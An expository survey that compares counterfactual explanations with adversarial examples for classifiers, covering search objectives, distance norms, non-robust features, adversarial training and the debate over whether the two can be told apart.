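# Counterfactual explanations and the non-robust features of classifiers

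## Counterfactual explanations, adversarial examples and non-robust features

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes, such as loan applications into accepted and refused, or medical scans into those with and without a tumour. Many classifiers are neural networks, whose outputs depend on thousands or millions of numbers set during training, and a list of those numbers would not help a refused applicant understand the decision. A counterfactual explanation is a changed version of the input that the classifier puts in a chosen other class. It is shown to a person to explain the original decision without describing the inside of the network.

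Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed counterfactual explanations for automated decisions about people. In their example, a loan applicant is told that the bank refused the loan because their annual income was £30,000, and would have offered it if their income had been £45,000. The applicant can act on this explanation or dispute it without knowing how the model works.

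A counterfactual explanation for an image classifier's decision is a second image. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues, 2026) describes a brain or body scan that a classifier has marked as showing a tumour. The counterfactual is a scan that is as similar as possible to the original but that the same classifier puts in the other class. A doctor can compare the two to judge whether the diagnosis depended on the shape, size or texture of some region. The paper sets three requirements for a counterfactual: validity (the classifier gives the chosen answer), proximity (the change is small) and plausibility (the result looks like real data). A further requirement is faithfulness, which means that the change should show what the target classifier, the one whose decision needs explaining, responds to.

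In practice, a search for a small, valid change to a scan often returns a scan that looks exactly like the original. This is an adversarial example, an input changed so that the classifier's answer flips although the true class stays the same. The doctor then has two scans that look identical but have opposite diagnoses, and learns nothing about tumours from them. Much of the work on visual counterfactuals tries to exclude such changes. But the classifier does respond to them, so an explanation that excludes them may leave out part of what determines its answers.

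### The search for a counterfactual

Write x for the original input, x′ for the changed one, f(x′) for the classifier's score and y′ for the score that the explanation should reach. Wachter and colleagues look for the x′ that minimises

λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first term is zero when the changed input gets the target score y′. The second is the distance between the two inputs, and λ sets how much the score counts relative to the distance. If λ is small, the best solution barely changes the input and misses the target, so they solve the problem repeatedly, raising λ until the score is close enough to y′. Unlike training, this search keeps the network's weights fixed and changes the input.

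Both procedures use gradients. The gradient of the score with respect to the input gives, for each number in the input, the rate at which the score rises as that number increases. Backpropagation, the standard algorithm for training networks, computes all these rates in one pass. The search moves every number a little in the direction that lowers the objective, computes the gradient again at the new point, and repeats. It can settle in a local minimum, a point that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall, so Wachter and colleagues start it from several random points. They suggest offering the different minima to the person as alternative explanations.

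The choice of distance matters a great deal, as one of their demonstrations shows. A small network predicts law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grade-point average and entrance exam score, and the search looks for changes that would raise a below-average student's prediction to the average. Three searches on the same network gave different results for a student with a grade-point average of 2.7 and an exam score of 18.3. With plain squared distance, the search set race, a variable that can only be 0 or 1, to −1. When they forced race to a legal value, the search proposed a grade-point average of 8.4, which no American college awards. After they rescaled each variable by its spread in the data, it proposed a grade-point average of 2.9 and an exam score of 34.1.

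### The same search as an attack

Four years earlier, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, had set out to find the smallest change r to an image x that would make a network give it a chosen wrong label l. They could not solve this exactly for a neural network, so they minimised

c · |r| + loss(x + r, l)

with pixel values kept between 0 and 1. The loss is low when the network answers l, and they searched for a value of c at which the label flipped. Dividing the expression by c gives |r| plus 1/c times the loss. This is the distance to the original plus a weighted loss towards the chosen class, with 1/c in the place of λ. Wachter and colleagues use a squared error where Szegedy and colleagues use a classification loss, and the two groups favour different distances, but the form is the same.

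The attack worked on every network and every image tested. In the paper's best-known illustration, AlexNet labels a row of altered photographs "ostrich", though they look the same as the originals. The average distortion was about 0.0065 on the scale from 0 to 1. Many of the altered images also fooled networks with other architectures or trained on other data, which made it hard to dismiss the effect as a quirk of one network.

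Wachter and colleagues knew of this work and called an adversarial perturbation "a counterfactual by a different name". *Semantics and explanation* (2020) treats the search for counterfactuals and the search for adversarial examples as formally equivalent, and adds that using a different distance does not change the nature of the method. In *Towards Non-Adversarial Algorithmic Recourse* (2024), Leemann, Pawelczyk and colleagues give one general objective that covers several popular explanation methods and several popular attacks. It also covers attacks that cap the size of the change instead of minimising a distance, if every change above the cap is treated as infinitely far away. They conclude that the two kinds of method cannot be distinguished by their implementation. Researchers still dispute whether the results differ in some other way, such as the true class of the changed input.

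### Three ways to measure a change

Three distances, or norms, recur in this literature. The L1 norm of a change is the sum of the absolute changes to the numbers in the input. The L2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The L∞ (L-infinity) norm is the largest absolute change to any single number.

The L1, L2 and L∞ norms can rank the same two changes differently. Changing one pixel by 0.5 has size 0.5 in all three norms. Changing 10,000 pixels by 0.005 each has an L1 size of 50 and an L2 size of 0.5, but an L∞ size of only 0.005. A search that minimises L1 therefore tends to alter a few numbers a lot, while one that minimises L∞ alters everything slightly. Wachter and colleagues recommend minimising L1, with each variable scaled by its typical variation, because people can take in a change to two variables but not to two hundred.

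Research on attacks often uses L∞. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, justify it by the precision of digital images. A file with 8 bits per pixel cannot record differences below 1/255 of the brightness range, so a classifier should ignore a change that stays below this limit at every pixel. They then show why even a simple classifier responds to such changes. Suppose the score is a weighted sum of n inputs, with weights of average size m. An attacker who raises every input with a positive weight by ε, and lowers every input with a negative weight by ε, raises the score by ε·m·n. The L∞ size of the change is still ε, but its effect on the score grows with n, which is large for images.

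The fast gradient sign method applies the same recipe to a neural network by multiplying the sign of each entry of the gradient by ε. Goodfellow and colleagues also tried it on a logistic regression that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s, a case where the method finds the exact worst-case perturbation. The error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% with ε at 0.25. The perturbation, which is the pattern of signs of the model's weights, looked unrelated to 3s and 7s to a human observer.

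None of the three norms measures how large a change looks to a person. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) uses L∞ as a stand-in for visual similarity and leaves better measures to later work.

### The data manifold and diffusion models

Nearly every possible grid of pixel values looks like static. Photographs, scans and handwritten digits occupy a very small part of the space of possible inputs, and researchers call this part the data manifold. Wachter and colleagues suspected that adversarial images lie slightly outside it. They concluded that a counterfactual must come from a possible world, and that this matters at least as much as closeness to the original. Researchers usually follow this advice by approximating the manifold with a generative model, a network trained to produce new samples like its training data, and searching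 for counterfactuals only among its possible outputs. This restriction does not by definition exclude adversarial examples, because an image can look entirely realistic, change the classifier's prediction and still belong to its original class. Such an image is called an on-manifold adversarial example.

Much recent work on images uses a diffusion model as the generator. During training, the program mixes a real image with random noise in known proportions, and a network learns to predict the noise from the mixture. To make a new image, the program starts from pure noise and repeatedly removes part of the noise the network predicts, usually adding a little fresh noise each time, until a clean image remains. Oueslati and colleagues describe the standard procedure for making a counterfactual. The program adds noise to the given image only up to an intermediate level, so that the overall layout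 survives, then removes the noise while steering each step towards the chosen class. The steering can come from the gradient of a classifier, while the diffusion model keeps the result realistic.

### Useful, robust and non-robust features

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue that classifiers respond to changes people cannot see because those changes alter patterns that really do predict the class. This is the most influential explanation. Their definitions are for two classes, with the label y equal to +1 or −1. A feature is any function f that turns an input into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data.

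- A feature is ρ-useful, for some ρ above 0, if the average of y · f(x) over the data is at least ρ. In other words, the feature tends to have the same sign as the label.
- A useful feature is γ-robustly useful, for some γ above 0, if the average is still at least γ after an adversary has changed each input, within a permitted set of perturbations, so as to make y · f as small as possible.
- A useful, non-robust feature is ρ-useful for some ρ clearly above 0, but is not γ-robustly useful for any γ of 0 or more. It helps on ordinary data, and an adversary can reverse its link with the label.

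*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes a data model that illustrates these definitions with numbers. One strong feature equals the label 95% of the time and its opposite otherwise, so its average agreement with the label is 0.9. There are also many weak features. If each averages 0.05 in one class and −0.05 in the other, with random noise of variance 1, a single weak feature predicts the label correctly about 52% of the time. Averaging 3,600 of them cancels most of the noise and predicts the label correctly more than 99% of the time, so a classifier trained for accuracy will use them.

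An adversary that can move every feature by up to 0.1 can lower the strong feature's agreement with the label from 0.9 to 0.8, so that feature remains robustly useful. The same adversary can lower each weak feature's agreement from 0.05 to −0.05. All the weak features then point to the wrong class, and a classifier that only averages them drops below 1% accuracy. Tsipras and colleagues prove that this trade-off is unavoidable for such data, because any classifier with at least 99% accuracy on ordinary inputs has at most 19% accuracy against this adversary.

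Whether a feature is robust depends on which perturbations people choose to permit. People often fail to recognise non-robust features, but the definition doesn't require this, and there are exceptions. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction (2020)* recounts an experiment in which people guessed what label a computer would give to adversarial images, and they did well above chance for most of the images.

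Non-robust features also differ from spurious ones. Suppose that most of the tumour scans in a training set come from one hospital, which prints its name in the corner. The name correlates with the diagnosis in that data but has nothing to do with tumours, so it is a spurious feature. It is also plainly visible, and an imperceptible perturbation will not remove it. *Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is The Solution* (2026) describes such shortcuts as correlations specific to one environment, which may break when conditions change. A non-robust feature, by contrast, can remain predictive on new scans from anywhere and fail only under a perturbation chosen to reverse it. The distinction matters for explanations. A counterfactual that erases the hospital's name is a very good one because it exposes a fault that the hospital can see and fix.

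Ilyas and colleagues trained classifiers on adversarial images, each relabelled with the wrong class it was made to produce. The classifiers did well on ordinary photographs, which is evidence that non-robust features carry real information. Ilyas and colleagues do not claim that every adversarial example arises from non-robust features. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls examples that do not directly use these features "adversarial bugs".

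Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, propose another mechanism and note that the field has no consensus. Superposition means that a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap. An attacker can then change many unrelated features slightly and produce a large false reading of another one. In small artificial networks, where they could measure superposition exactly, more superposition generally came with more vulnerability, and adversarial training reduced both. For a real image network they had only indirect measurements. The two accounts may be compatible. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) proposes that adversarial training makes a network drop its non-robust features, which leaves it fewer to store, and reports that on synthetic data with known features the dropped ones were exactly the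 non-robust set. The mechanism matters for explanations because, if a flip comes from overlap inside the network, the change shows how the network stores features and reveals little about any pattern in the data.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training is the main method for making a classifier ignore small worst-case changes. Ordinary training looks for weights that make the average loss on the training data small. Mądry and colleagues put a second optimisation inside the first:

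minimise over the weights: the average of [ the maximum, over permitted perturbations δ, of loss(x + δ, y) ]

The inner maximisation attacks the current network. It takes repeated gradient-sign steps that raise the loss, and after each step it moves the input back into the permitted range around the original. The outer minimisation then updates the weights to lower the loss on the attacked inputs. This training is slow because the attack has to be run again whenever the network changes.

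The resulting robust classifier partly resists attacks of the kind and size used in training. The best 2017 network for small colour photographs kept 46% accuracy under the strongest attacks that Mądry and colleagues tried, and the one for handwritten digits kept more than 89%. In the phrase "robust counterfactuals", "robust" often means instead that the explanations stay valid when the input or the model changes slightly, as in *A Survey on the Robustness of Feature Importance and Counterfactual Explanations* (Mishra, Dutta and colleagues, 2023).

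### One strong feature and 400 weak ones

In a small version of the data model above, a classifier's score is 2 times one strong feature plus 0.1 times each of 400 weak features. A positive score means one class and a negative score means the other. For an input where the strong feature is 1 and each weak feature is 0.05, the strong feature contributes 2 to the score and the weak features together contribute 400 × 0.1 × 0.05, which is also 2. The score is 4, and a counterfactual has to lower it to 0, where the class flips.

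The smallest change that reaches the decision boundary depends on the norm used to measure it. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), the distance to the boundary for a linear score is the score divided by a measure of the weights that depends on the norm. With one weight of size 2 and 400 of size 0.1, the divisor for L1 is the largest absolute weight, 2. For L2 it is the square root of the sum of the squared weights, √(4 + 400 × 0.01) = √8. For L∞ it is the sum of the absolute weights, 2 + 40 = 42.

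| Norm minimised | Size of the smallest change | Strong feature falls by | Each weak feature falls by | Share of the flip due to weak features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0% |
| L2 | 1.41 | 1 | 0.05 | 50% |
| L∞ | 0.095 | 0.095 | 0.095 | 95% |

The L1 change alters only the strong feature, because moving it by one unit affects the classifier's output twenty times as much as moving a weak feature by one unit. The strong feature goes from 1 to −1, and anyone who can perceive it sees the reversal. The L∞ change lowers the strong feature only from 1 to about 0.905, which still plainly indicates the original class, but it moves each weak feature from 0.05 to about −0.045. A person who perceives only the strong feature would call the result an adversarial example.

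The L2 change lies between these two. *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples* (Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues, 2021) derives the change that the method of Wachter and colleagues makes for a linear score with L2 distance and a suitable λ. Each feature changes by its weight times the missing score divided by the squared length of the weight vector, which here is −4/8 times its weight. The attack DeepFool makes exactly the same change.

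Adversarial training would push this classifier's weights on the weak features towards zero. On an ordinary input like this one, each weak feature adds 0.005 to the score, but if an attacker may move every feature by 0.1, each can be made to subtract 0.005 instead. The full attack can lower the score by 0.1 × 42 = 4.2, from 4 to −0.2, which makes the answer wrong. A model that has dropped the weak features has a score of 2, and the same attack only lowers it to 1.8. To flip this model's answer, the strong feature must fall by 1, so the smallest L∞ change is 1, more than ten times the 0.095 that sufficed for the full model. The gain is specific to L∞. In L2, the smallest flip has length 1.41 for the full model and 1 for the reduced model, so the reduced model is easier to flip.

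The exact shares in the table do not carry over to real networks, because real networks are not linear. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports marked non-linear behaviour even within small perturbations, and more of it in the direction of an attack than in a random direction. This counts against Goodfellow and colleagues' view that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear. The example makes a weaker assumption than that view does, requiring only a classifier whose output depends partly on many weak signals.

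The obvious human-readable explanation of the full model moves only the strong feature, from 1 to −1. This change is valid, easy to see, and the smallest possible in L1, but it leaves out the weak features, which contributed half of the score of 4. The same kind of explanation for the reduced model moves the strong feature from 1 to 0 and leaves nothing out. Someone shown either explanation would conclude that the classifier relies on the strong feature, though that feature accounts for all of the reduced model's score and only half of the full model's.

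Ilyas and colleagues concluded more generally that as long as models rely on non-robust features, we should not expect explanations that are both meaningful to people and faithful to the model. One response is to train the classifier to stop using those features, but the explanation then describes a different classifier from the original. The other is to keep the classifier and restrict the search to changes that people can read. In the example, this restriction produces the L1 answer, which omits the 400 weak features even though the model still uses them.

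## Arguments and proofs about whether the two are the same

The same search can produce both counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples, so any difference between them must lie in the results or in how people use them. Researchers have looked for this difference in the distance the search minimises, whether the changed input could occur in reality, what the changed features mean to people, and whether the classifier's new prediction is correct.

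### Distances and possible worlds

Wachter and colleagues took their definition of a counterfactual from philosophy. In David Lewis's theory, "if A were the case, B would be the case" is true when B holds in the closest possible world in which A holds. Wachter and colleagues applied a similar idea to beliefs, saying that a fact explains a person's belief if the person would give up the belief were the fact false. They point out that such a statement describes only the belief, which may be mistaken. For example, if someone trusts a colleague more for being a Capricorn, the star sign explains the trust but doesn't justify it.

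An adversarial perturbation gives a true counterfactual statement about the classifier: if these pixels had been slightly different, it would have answered otherwise. Wachter and colleagues therefore distinguished adversarial examples from counterfactual explanations on two other grounds: the standard attacks use distances that spread small changes over many variables, and the altered images seem not to come from a possible world. They presented the second point as informal, and they thought counterfactuals would not be reliable explanations for images until researchers could better characterise the space of real images.

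In *Semantics and explanation*, Browne and Swift reject both grounds. They answer the first with an attack by Su and colleagues that changes a single pixel, which in most cases was enough to push a network into at least one wrong class. The change is as sparse as possible and a person can see it, but it explains nothing. They answer the second by pointing out that people have printed adversarial images, photographed them with poor cameras and still fooled the classifier, so such images are plainly possible.

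The reply about sparsity succeeds, because a single counterexample is enough. The reply about possible worlds is weaker. A printed attack shows that someone can make an adversarial image, but Wachter and colleagues were asking whether such an image resembles those that cameras and scanners ordinarily produce. Browne and Swift concede that noise with such specific properties is unlikely to arise by chance. But realism would not be enough to distinguish counterfactual explanations from adversarial examples, since on-manifold adversarial examples look realistic and still change the classifier's output.

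A better distance measure might also fail to help. Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, observes that many adversarial images are almost identical to their originals. Any measure that matches human judgement would place them close to the originals, so a search for the closest image that changes the classification would still return them. He suspects this is partly because the classifiers have not learned the robust concepts people use to tell objects apart, but he leaves the question to experiments.

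### What the changed features mean

Browne and Swift argue that the two differ in semantics, meaning the relation between a feature and what it stands for. A counterfactual about income explains a loan decision to the applicant, who knows what income is. The same computation can show that a picture counts as a building because one pixel is red, but this explains nothing because nobody can use that fact. Their account also covers explanations that discredit a decision. A rejected job applicant learns something important if the counterfactual changes the applicant's race.

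One proposal for image classifiers is to run the search over the network's internal units instead of its pixels. In an invented example, a network labels an image "building" because a unit that usually responds to hubcaps has an activation of 0.32. If the activation had been 0.87, the network would have labelled the image "car". The method requires units with stable meanings. Researchers have found some, such as a unit for sports balls, but they have also found a unit that responds to cats, foxes and cars, and others with no apparent meaning.

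Freiesleben raises two objections. The first is that classifiers with meaningful inputs can still be attacked. Ballet and colleagues attacked classifiers whose inputs were ordinary named variables by altering the variables that experts said were irrelevant to the decision. The second is that an explanation does not require meaningful inputs, since other groups have produced what look like meaningful counterfactuals for images without using any of the network's higher-level concepts.

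The first objection is weaker than it seems. In Freiesleben's own example, an applicant gets a loan by claiming two more pets than they own. The published version, Freiesleben (2021), adds that the bank's model had learned from past data that pet owners tend to repay. The false claim is an attack, but the statement "with two more pets, you would have received the loan" is also an excellent explanation, because it exposes a silly rule. An adversarial change to a meaningful variable can therefore be informative, as Browne and Swift's account predicts. The second objection is more serious. A single pixel means little, but thousands of pixels that change together can form a shape that people recognize, so the whole change can have meaning even when the separate inputs have none.

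### Misclassification as the dividing line

Another proposal separates the two by their aims. The review *Counterfactual Explanations and Algorithmic Recourses for Machine Learning* (2020) argues that the terms are not interchangeable, because attackers want imperceptible changes while explainers want changes to few variables. It adds that attackers rarely consider whether an input is realistic or whether a person could act on the change. Freiesleben answers that these aims vary with the user. An attacker may prefer a realistic input because it is harder to detect, and a loan applicant may want an explanation to deceive the bank. He wants a definition that does not depend on anyone's intentions.

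One argument that counterfactuals and adversarial examples are different concepts starts from an imaginary classifier that gives the correct answer for every input that has one. A search for the nearest input that it labels differently can still find a counterfactual. Starting from a handwritten 3, the search might return a 9 that resembles it. But the classifier has no adversarial examples, because nobody can fool it.

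Freiesleben then gives formal definitions for a classifier f, an original input x and a distance d:

- An alternative to x is any input x′ for which f(x′) differs from f(x).
- A counterfactual is an alternative at the smallest possible distance from x.
- An input is misclassified if f gives it a class other than its true label, the objectively correct class, which human experts often supply.
- An adversarial is a misclassified alternative whose distance from x is less than some chosen ε.

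A counterfactual explanation presents a counterfactual in a way that a person can understand, whereas an adversarial example is any depiction of an adversarial, even one that a person can't understand.

The definitions treat proximity differently because attacks and explanations serve different purposes. An attack that changes the input slightly more than necessary is still an attack, and often transfers better to other models, but an explanation that does so can mislead. Suppose the nearest alternative for a rejected applicant raises her salary, and a slightly more distant one raises it equally but also changes her gender. If the model ignores gender, the second alternative wrongly suggests that gender mattered. Freiesleben treats the difference over proximity as less important than the difference over misclassification. An input that is close but not closest may still explain something,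 whereas a correctly classified input cannot serve as an attack.

The definitions of counterfactuals and adversarial examples overlap. The closest input to a tumour scan that the classifier assigns to a different class may be misclassified and lie within ε of the scan, in which case it is both. Freiesleben expects this to happen often with images. Training images fill a tiny part of the input space, and images of different classes lie far apart in it, but the classifier must still assign every input to one of a few classes. A nearby input with a different class therefore probably lies where the classifier had no training data and its output is unreliable. Tabular data has fewer dimensions and simpler dependencies, and explanation methods usually change few variables, so the closest input with a different class is more often a sensible one.

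### Inputs with no clear true label

The definition of an adversarial requires a true label, and Freiesleben acknowledges that some inputs have none, because experts disagree about them or because they are unrealistic. Such inputs cannot be adversarials. Suppose the smallest change that flips a classifier's label for a scan adds a smudge that half of a panel of radiologists would call a tumour. The altered scan is a counterfactual but not an adversarial, however little the doctor learns from it. The same is true if the altered scan looks like static.

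Browne and Swift observe that when a bank uses a model to decide on loans, there is no independent fact for the decision to match. One could choose a fact, such as whether the applicant would repay, but the definition would still not distinguish the dishonest form from the honest one in the pet example. An applicant who invents two pets and one who owns them submit identical data, and the definition attaches the true label to the data. If the applicant with the invented pets would have repaid anyway, the acceptance is correct and the form is not an adversarial example, although the applicant lied.

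Freiesleben's definition also has a surprising consequence when the classifier was wrong to begin with. Suppose it marks a healthy scan as showing a tumour, and an invisible change makes it answer "no tumour". The new answer is correct, so the changed scan is not an adversarial under this definition, but the doctor still has two scans that look identical and have opposite diagnoses. Requiring misclassification identifies the flips that could harm someone who relies on the classifier's answer. Whether a flip explains anything depends more on whether the true class changed too, so the definition of adversarial example introduced at the start requires the true class to stay the same.

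The case of a perfect classifier thus shows that the two words have different meanings, but it cannot show that a search on a real classifier will return an input that fits one and not the other. Pawelczyk and colleagues address that question by comparing what particular methods return.

### The linear case

For a linear score the whole search can be solved by hand. Let the score be f(x) = w·x + b, where w is the list of weights, let s be the target score, and measure distance by the squared L2 norm. With δ for the change x′ − x, the objective of Wachter and colleagues becomes

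λ(f(x) + w·δ − s)² + ‖δ‖²

Only the part of δ that points along w affects the score. Any part at right angles to w makes the change longer and gains nothing, so the best δ is t·w for some number t. Substituting this gives

λ(t‖w‖² − (s − f(x)))² + t²‖w‖²

The derivative with respect to t is zero when t = λ(s − f(x)) / (1 + λ‖w‖²), so the solution is

δ = λ(s − f(x))w / (1 + λ‖w‖²)

This change closes a fraction λ‖w‖² / (1 + λ‖w‖²) of the gap between the original score and the target. The fraction is below 1 for every finite λ, so the search always stops a little short, and raising λ brings it closer. In the limit of large λ the change becomes (s − f(x))w / ‖w‖². If the target is the decision boundary, s is 0 and the change is

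δ = −f(x)w / ‖w‖²

No change with a smaller L2 norm than this one reaches the boundary. A change of length ‖δ‖ can move the score by at most ‖w‖·‖δ‖, so moving it by |f(x)| requires a change of length at least |f(x)| / ‖w‖, which is exactly the length of this one. This change is also DeepFool's step. Pawelczyk and colleagues derive the same result with λ multiplying the distance instead of the loss, so in their notation the two solutions become equal as λ goes to 0.

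They also compare the search with an attack by Carlini and Wagner, which minimizes the squared distance plus c times a loss. For two classes, the loss is proportional to how far the score lies on the wrong side of the boundary and is zero on the right side. The attack moves the input by c·w, which equals the explanation's limit when c is (s − f(x)) / ‖w‖². If the target is the boundary, a larger c makes no difference, because the loss is already zero there and going further would only add distance.

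Both methods in the third pair search inside a generative model. C-CHVAE, an explanation method, uses a variational autoencoder, which has one network that compresses an input into a short code and another that turns codes back into inputs. It looks for the smallest change to the code that changes the classifier's prediction, while holding protected variables fixed. The natural adversarial example attack (NAE) also searches over codes. Pawelczyk and colleagues prove that the two methods have the same objective if they use the same networks and no variable is protected.

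These results all assume that the score is linear, at least near the input, and that distance is measured in L2, which Pawelczyk and colleagues chose to make the comparison fair. The derivations also leave out the attack's requirement that values stay between 0 and 1. Wachter and colleagues recommend a scaled L1 distance instead. For a linear score, that would put the entire change into one variable, which is very different from DeepFool's answer, but an attack that minimised the same L1 distance would find the same change. The proofs therefore show that an explanation and an attack agree when they measure distance in the same way. They do not address the claim that explanations should use a different distance.

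### How tight the bounds are

When the settings do not match exactly, Pawelczyk and colleagues give upper bounds on how far apart the two solutions can be. With λ on the loss, as in the derivation above, their bound for the search of Wachter and colleagues and DeepFool is

‖ λ(s − f(x))(I − λwwᵀ / (1 + λ‖w‖²)) + (f(x) / ‖w‖²)I ‖ · ‖w‖

Here I is the identity matrix, wwᵀ is the matrix of all pairwise products of the weights, and the norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. The bound is smaller when the original score is near the target and when the weights are small.

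The bound is also very loose for large λ, where it matters most. For s = 0, the formulas above give the exact distance between the two solutions as |f(x)| / (‖w‖(1 + λ‖w‖²)), which shrinks towards zero as λ grows. The bound grows without limit because the matrix norm includes directions at right angles to w, in which neither method moves. For the linear classifier with 400 weak features, which had a score of 4 and a ‖w‖² of 8, the two solutions are 0.017 apart at λ = 10, while the bound is about 112.

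For C-CHVAE and NAE, the bound is L times the sum of the two search radii, where L limits how much the generator can magnify a change to the code. The proof uses only the fact that both searches start from the same code, so any two searches with those radii would satisfy the bound, even if they went in opposite directions. Pawelczyk and colleagues found no violations of their bounds in experiments, but satisfying such loose bounds is only weak evidence of similarity. Their direct comparisons are more informative.

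### Tests on real data

Pawelczyk and colleagues used three data sets: Adult (48,842 people, to predict whether income exceeds $50,000), COMPAS (10,000 defendants, with bail decisions) and German Credit (1,000 credit applications). They trained a logistic regression, which has a linear score, and a small neural network on each data set. They then ran the explanation methods and the attacks on the same test cases to turn unfavourable predictions into favourable ones, using L2 distance throughout and allowing any variable to change.

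One of their measures is the Spearman rank correlation between the two changes. It is 1 when ranking the variables by their change gives the same order for both methods, and 0 when the two orders are unrelated. The table gives the average for the logistic regression, then the average for the neural network.

| Explanation method and attack | COMPAS | Adult | German Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter search and Carlini–Wagner | 0.88 / 0.93 | 0.95 / 0.92 | 0.92 / 0.98 |
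| Wachter search and DeepFool | 0.91 / 0.97 | 0.92 / 0.93 | 0.92 / 0.97 |
| C-CHVAE and NAE | 0.94 / 1.00 | 0.90 / 0.98 | 0.99 / 0.99 |
| Wachter search and NAE | 0.57 / 0.71 | 0.83 / 0.74 | 0.44 / 0.71 |
| C-CHVAE and Carlini–Wagner | 0.67 / 0.67 | 0.86 / 0.70 | 0.52 / 0.72 |
| C-CHVAE and DeepFool | 0.68 / 0.65 | 0.80 / 0.63 | 0.57 / 0.72 |

An explanation method and an attack that search the same space agree at 0.88 or above, for both the neural networks and the linear models. Agreement falls to between 0.44 and 0.86 when one method changes the inputs directly and the other works through a generator. The near-perfect agreement between C-CHVAE and NAE is weaker evidence of similarity than it appears, because both used the same encoder and decoder in these experiments.

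Their other measure counts the inputs for which the two results lie within a small distance of each other, at thresholds of 0.02, 0.05 and 0.1 per variable on data scaled from 0 to 1. The search of Wachter and colleagues often matched DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack on this measure too. Some matches would occur even if the methods changed the input in different directions, because both make only tiny changes when an applicant is already close to the decision boundary. The rank correlation does not have this weakness, but it ignores the size of the changes.

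Given these results, it is hard to argue that a method avoids adversarial examples because its designers meant it to explain. But the results do not show that its outputs are adversarial examples, because the comparison counts anything an attack returns as one, and Pawelczyk and colleagues did not check whether the true class had stayed the same. If DeepFool flips a credit decision by raising income and lowering debt, the new applicant may actually be a better risk, in which case the attack has produced a reasonable explanation. On Freiesleben's perfect classifier, an explanation method and an attack could return identical inputs, none of them adversarial. Agreement between the two methods is therefore equally good evidence that the attack produces explanations and that the explanation method produces adversarial examples. Someone has to examine the changed inputs to tell which is true. The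 tests also included no images, only tables with named variables, where a person can make sense of most changes.

### Faithfulness against plausibility

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) restates Jacovi and Goldberg's 2020 distinction between plausibility and faithfulness. An interpretation is plausible if it convinces people and faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer, and it can be one without the other. *Counterfactual Training* (2026) defines both terms for counterfactuals using probability. A counterfactual is plausible if it almost certainly belongs among real inputs of the chosen class, and faithful if it almost certainly belongs among the inputs that the model associates with that class.

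If a model has learned the real distribution of each class, these two conditions coincide. They differ when the model relies on non-robust features, because it may then treat an input as typical of the chosen class even though people see no difference from the original. A minimal adversarial example would often fail both conditions, because it stops just past the decision boundary and the model treats it as a borderline case. It is still faithful in the narrower sense that it correctly shows a change the model responds to.

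There is a strong case for showing people such changes, because the doctor wants to know why this classifier marked this scan. If faint patterns supplied half of the evidence, a counterfactual that only shrinks a dark region presents half of the reason as the whole reason. The doctor has no way to notice, because the new scan looks convincing and the classifier does give it the other answer. Wachter and colleagues warn of a similar mistake with protected attributes. A counterfactual that leaves race unchanged is not evidence that race was irrelevant. In their law-school data, the explanations for black students changed race while those for white students did not, although the same network scored both groups. Restricting the search to readable changes also favours what doctors already understand about tumours. It hides the most where the classifier differs most from medical practice, which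 is where a doctor most needs the explanation. Two scans that look identical but receive opposite diagnoses at least show that the classifier depends on something doctors cannot see.

The argument for readable changes is that an explanation should help somebody understand. Browne and Swift hold that "there can be no explanation without semantics", and a doctor learns nothing from a pattern of noise, even an accurate one. They also cite Miller's survey of research on everyday explanation, which found that people rarely give the complete cause of an event. A valid, readable counterfactual is therefore not faulty just because it leaves something out, and what it does include is true.

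An adversarial change is also selective, and it reflects the choice of norm as well as the classifier. In the example with 400 weak features, the norm alone determined whether those features accounted for nearly all of the flip or none of it. If Freiesleben is right that many nearby flips lie where the classifier had no training data, the change may show how the classifier fails there but little about why it classified the original scan as it did.

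Both sides can therefore truthfully say that the other input would have received the other answer. But a reader cannot infer from either kind of change alone that the original decision rested on the changed features. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* treats faithfulness as a matter of degree and would credit an explanation in proportion to the correct predictions it yields about the model. By that standard, the explanation "the classifier relies on the size of this region" gains credit if visible changes to the region have the expected effect, and loses credit if the answer flips while the region stays the same. How much it loses depends on how much of the classifier's evidence is non-robust and on which predictions the user needs. A loan applicant deciding what to change before reapplying does not need predictions about imperceptible perturbations, but an engineer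 checking a tumour classifier before a hospital adopts it does.

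## Whether the usual scores detect adversarial changes

Whether a changed input is an adversarial example depends on its true class, which people can usually judge by looking if the input is an image. But an experiment can produce thousands of images, so researchers rate counterfactuals with automatic scores. Neural networks compute most of these scores, and adversarial changes may affect those networks too.

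### What each score rewards

The flip rate, or target accuracy, is the share of changed inputs that the target classifier puts in the chosen class. A successful attack gets 100%, so the flip rate cannot distinguish attacks from explanations. Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics*, compared five methods on animal photographs. All five had flip rates between 92% and 98%, although Zaher and colleagues judged many of the images adversarial.

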